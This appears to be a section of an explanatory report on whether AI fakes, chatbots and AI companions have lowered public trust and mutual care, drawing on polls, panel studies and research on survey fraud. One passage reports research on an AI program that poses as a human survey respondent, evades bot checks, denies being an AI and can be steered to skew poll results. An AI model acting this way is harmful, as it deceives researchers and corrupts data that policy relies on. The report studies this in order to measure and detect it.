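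People mostly trusted the agencies more when their own party ran them. Everyone lived through the same spread of AI fakes between 2024 and 2026, yet Republicans' trust nearly doubled. Donald Trump was president in both 2020 and 2026, so comparing those years removes most of the effect of a change in the governing party. Republicans' trust was the same in both, independents' was slightly higher in 2026, and Democrats' was 15 points lower. Fakes could hardly have lowered only Democrats' trust, so a likelier cause is how the government behaved or how Democrats saw it.

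Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has followed the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become the more doubtful party by February 2026. Vaccination is one exception in the AP-NORC survey. Fortune (2026) reports that about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents had little or no trust in federal information on the subject.

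Trust in the federal government was also falling long before chatbots existed. The Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026) describes a downward trend from 1960 in a series that Pew compiled from many polls. In 2025, 17% of Americans trusted the government to do what is right always or most of the time.

### Trust in news, video and chatbots

If AI fakes were making people doubt evidence in general, trust should have fallen for news as well, and most of all for the places where fakes circulate. AP-NORC asked about many of the same sources in earlier years. These are the shares who trusted each one at least moderately for information about the government:

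| Source | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local television news | 67% | 60% | 59% |
| National television networks | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| National newspapers | 52% | 50% | 51% |
| State government | 61% | 51% | 51% |
| YouTube and other online video | 28% | 35% | 42% |
| Social media | 28% | 33% | 35% |
| AI chatbots | not asked | 18% | 29% |

Trust in television and state government fell between 2020 and 2024, then stayed level while AI video became far more convincing. Trust in online video rose throughout. Some of that added trust may be misplaced, but a survey of trust alone can't measure how much.

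Answers to another question in the survey fit the spread of fakes better. AP-NORC asked people how likely they were to consider information factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it. The share who answered "not too" or "not at all" likely rose from 18% in 2020 to 22% in 2024 and 26% in 2026. Deepfakes could help explain this rise, but the share who doubted facts verified by federal agencies rose by about as much, from 26% to 35%, and that doubt has little to do with images. It may also be reasonable for people to be more cautious about video when fakes are common.

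The share of people who said it was difficult to know whether information was true fell from 47% in 2019 to 30% in 2020, and was 28% in 2026. However, people may not notice when a fake fools them.

AP-NORC also asked directly about AI:

- 34% expected AI to make it harder to know what information about the government is true, 22% expected it to make this easier, and 43% expected neither.
- 42% found it difficult to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 20% found it easy.
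- 52% thought AI would do more to hurt than to help society over the next ten years, up from 44% in a separate poll in September 2025.
- 49% had little or no confidence that information from AI is reliable, down from 64% in 2024.

The first and third answers are predictions, and someone can expect AI to harm society and still trust their neighbours as much as ever. The fourth suggests that people have become both more confident in AI's answers and more worried about its effects.

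A smaller survey helps explain how confidence can grow among people who have met false answers. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users and interviewed 12 of them. The most common problems were oversimplified answers (encountered by 54%) and outdated information (42%). Users who thought ChatGPT misled them often considered it less worth talking to. The interviewees became more cautious after a false answer, but some who had started out distrustful came to trust ChatGPT more once they saw how useful it was.

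Zhan and colleagues use Natale's term "banal deception" for these errors. Most would not count as AI deception in the sense used here, because an outdated answer usually serves nobody's goal. A survey of users tends to miss people who gave up on ChatGPT after it misled them, which makes users' trust look more resilient than it is. The questions were about trust in ChatGPT, so the results don't show whether a false answer made anyone trust other people less.

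### Social trust in the United States and abroad

For social trust, Pew Research Center (2026) has repeated one question since 2018, asking Americans whether most people can be trusted:

| Date of survey | Most people can be trusted |
|---|---|
| February–March 2018 | 57% |
| November–December 2018 | 52% |
| March 2020 | 53% |
| July–August 2021 | 59% |
| February 2025 | 55% |
| November 2025 | 46% |

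Social trust was still within its earlier range more than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It then fell nine points in nine months. AI fraud and fake video were spreading in 2025 and may have contributed, but the series can't separate their effect from that of the year's politics. Question order may also have affected the result. In Pew's published list for November 2025, the trust question follows one about the future of the American political system, in which 55% of people had little or no confidence. If the interviews followed that order, some people may have answered the trust question in a gloomier mood. Repeating the question in the same setting would show whether the fall was real and whether it has lasted.

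Trust also differs greatly between generations. In four polls of 4,500 people in 2026, Marquette University (2026) found that 77% of Americans born before 1960 said most people can be trusted, compared with 35% of those born in the 2000s. If young people keep their views as they age, social trust will fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that over ten years people like the younger group replace 15% of adults, all from the older group. The national figure would drop by 0.15 × 42, or about six points. Anyone who blamed AI for that drop would need to show that AI had made the young distrustful in the first place. (Young people may also become more trusting as they get older, in which case the fall would be smaller.)

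Comparisons between countries help even less. In a 25-country survey from spring 2025, Pew Research Center found that social trust was higher in wealthier countries than in middle-income ones. Wealthier people also tend to have better access to AI, so AI use might appear to increase social trust when wealth explains both. Pew Research Center (2025) advises caution even in comparing its surveys over time, because interview methods have changed in some countries. Americans, for example, used to answer by telephone and now mostly answer online.

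Results from the same survey depend heavily on how the question is worded. In Kenya, 20% said most people can be trusted, but 72% rated their fellow citizens' morality and ethics as good, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform*. In Turkey the figures were 14% and 51%. The pattern was reversed in the United States, where a majority said most people can be trusted but 53% called their fellow citizens' morals bad. *Americans most likely to question fellow citizens’ morals* (2026) reports that no other country in the survey had a majority who did. The two questions seem to measure different parts of social trust.

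### Helping one another and talking less

Other Pew Research Center surveys have found that Americans who trust others are more likely to help neighbours or friends in need. This finding compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that people helped less when social trust fell in 2025. People who often help may also come to trust others because of how their neighbours respond.

To test for a decline in mutual care, pollsters would have to ask the same people every year what help they had given and received. They would need to have started well before 2020, because the pandemic closed many places where people volunteer, and chatbots became popular shortly afterward. Pollsters could mistake a slow recovery from the pandemic for damage from AI, or miss such damage because the recovery hid it.

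Researchers have a longer record of how much people talk, which is one way people notice that somebody needs help. The psychologist Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague combined 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people aged 10 to 94 carried recorders that captured short stretches of sound at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, or about 28% in total. Pfeifer suspects that typed messages replaced some of the talk.

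The recordings ended three years before ChatGPT appeared, so chatbots had no part in this decline. But a researcher who started recording in 2022 and found the same yearly loss might easily have blamed them. To show that AI has made people talk less, researchers would have to find that the decline sped up.

### A year of chatbot use and loneliness

Panel studies question the same people repeatedly, so they can show which of two changes came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, which were four months apart. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots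 for social purposes, such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more also tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use didn't clearly predict a loss of connection.

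Dunn suggests that a year of chatbot use might change how isolated someone feels without changing their settled view of their relationships. The single question may also have picked up a link that isn't there. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

Folk and Dunn's panel improves on the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which couldn't show whether loneliness or heavy use came first. Folk and Dunn also asked about events such as moving house or the end of a relationship. After a breakup, people tended to feel less connected, but they didn't use chatbots more. This counts against the idea that breakups explain the whole link between loneliness and chatbot use, though an illness or a family quarrel could still drive both.

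"Social purposes" covers uses that may have opposite effects on care. Someone who rehearses an apology with a chatbot could report the same amount of social use as someone who talks to it every evening in place of a friend. In a separate experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who practised it with an AI were more likely to later have it than those who talked to the AI about something else.

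The panel can't isolate the effects of deception either, because Folk and Dunn didn't record what the chatbots said about themselves or whether anyone believed it. They also didn't question the users' friends, who might have noticed a change.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with few social ties had lower well-being if they turned to AI companions for emotional support. That link alone doesn't show whether the lower well-being or the companion use came first, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that it may arise partly because lonely people seek company.

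### When distrust comes first

Studies of trust also face the question of which change comes first. Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, used surveys held every two weeks in the United States and Germany between May 2024 and February 2025. They expected that people who got more of their news from social media would later lose trust in the government.

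To test this, they followed 419 Americans and 1,649 Germans who had answered at least three times, with four to six weeks between answers. Their model separates each person's usual level of trust and social media use from temporary departures from it. This prevents someone who always distrusts the government and always uses social media from counting as evidence that one causes the other. If *T* is how far a person's trust is above its usual level, and *S* is how far their social media use is above its usual level, the core of the model is

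*T*₂ = *aT*₁ + *bS*₁

*S*₂ = *cS*₁ + *dT*₁

where 1 and 2 stand for successive answers. A negative *b* means that heavier use came before lower trust. A negative *d* means that lower trust came before heavier use. (The full model also includes traditional news, age, income and other characteristics.)

In Germany both were negative, but *d* was stronger, so the loss of trust mostly came first. The pattern faded when answers were three months or more apart. In the United States there was no clear pattern in either direction. Borukhson and colleagues consider the American result reasonably robust, but that sample was a quarter the size of the German one and its average age was 60, so the result may not apply to younger Americans.

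This panel covered social media and trust in the government, not AI and trust in strangers, but it is still useful as a warning. People who had lost trust in one source looked for another, and people who distrust others might turn to AI for the same reason. For example, a man who expects his friends to gossip may prefer to confide in a chatbot.

A survey could make a chatbot seem to greatly reduce trust when it has no effect, because distrustful people may be more likely to use it. Suppose 500 people in a town trust others and 500 don't, and the chatbot never changes anyone's mind. If 10% of the trusting people and 30% of the distrustful ones confide in it, it will have 50 trusting users and 150 distrustful ones. A survey would then find that only 25% of users trust others, compared with 56% of non-users.

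Even when distrust comes before chatbot use, the chatbot can do harm by prolonging it. If the man confides only in a chatbot, he never finds out that his friends would have kept his secret, so his mistaken distrust lasts longer. A panel study could test this by following people who already distrust others and checking whether those who start using a chatbot regain trust more slowly than those who don't.

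### AI-written answers to surveys

These survey findings assume that people, rather than AI programs, answered the questions. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI program that takes online surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard checks for inattentive or automated answers. It gave answers consistent with an invented age, income and education, and it denied being an AI when asked. Westwood also showed that someone could instruct such a program to change a poll's result.

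That shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI respondents on seven platforms that researchers use. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On the platforms, the share who failed ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on the version of Amazon's Mechanical Turk they used. The Prolific rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

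Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and suspect answers changed the results. The average rating was 0.86 among people tested in person and 2.33 on Mechanical Turk. After the researchers removed the answers that had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed clearly from the in-person average. The raw data would have made the public seem more accepting of this use of AI than it was.

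Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the danger and mixes up separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on an analysis that found little infiltration so far. The group that did the analysis has similar ties, though an outside researcher called the work rigorous. People also commit plenty of survey fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who trade tips and buy account numbers to earn money from surveys. These findings are compatible with Zhang's, since a well-guarded platform may have almost no AI respondents while a poorly guarded one has many.

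For a survey of trust, the danger is a false trend. If *h* is the share of people who trust others, *f* is the share of answers that come from AI, and *a* is the share of AI answers that express trust, the survey will report

(1 − *f*)*h* + *fa*

Suppose 55% of people trust others and nobody's opinion changes. If AI supplies 10% of the answers and always says that people can't be trusted, measured trust will fall to 49.5%. If it always says that they can, measured trust will rise to 59.5%, which could hide a real decline in trust. AI answers can also distort experiments. Westwood found that the program could guess what a researcher hoped to find and supply answers that confirmed it.

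AP-NORC's figures are less exposed than most because they come from a panel designed to represent American households, which is much harder to exploit than a platform anyone can join. But the response rate was 10.3%, and people who distrust strangers may be less willing to answer a stranger's questions. Someone who stops responding to unknown callers and messages after a fraud could drop out of the surveys meant to detect the loss of trust.

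### How large a change surveys can rule out

The Pew series makes it unlikely that social trust in the United States collapsed in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and AP-NORC's results make a general collapse of trust in news between 2024 and 2026 unlikely. Neither rules out a smaller loss. AP-NORC would have to question about 8,700 people per poll, instead of about 1,000, to reduce the chance variation between two polls from nearly six percentage points to two, which represents more than five million US adults.

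A loss confined to a few people would be even harder to detect. If AI fraud left one adult in 200 unable to trust a voice on the telephone, the national figure would change by at most half a percentage point, even though the damage to those people and their families could be severe. Surveys of fraud victims and the relatives who depend on them would be much more likely to detect the loss.

Care can decline even when surveys show stable trust. A daughter who visits her father once a month instead of every week, because a companion device keeps him content, would still tell a pollster that most people can be trusted, and he might too.
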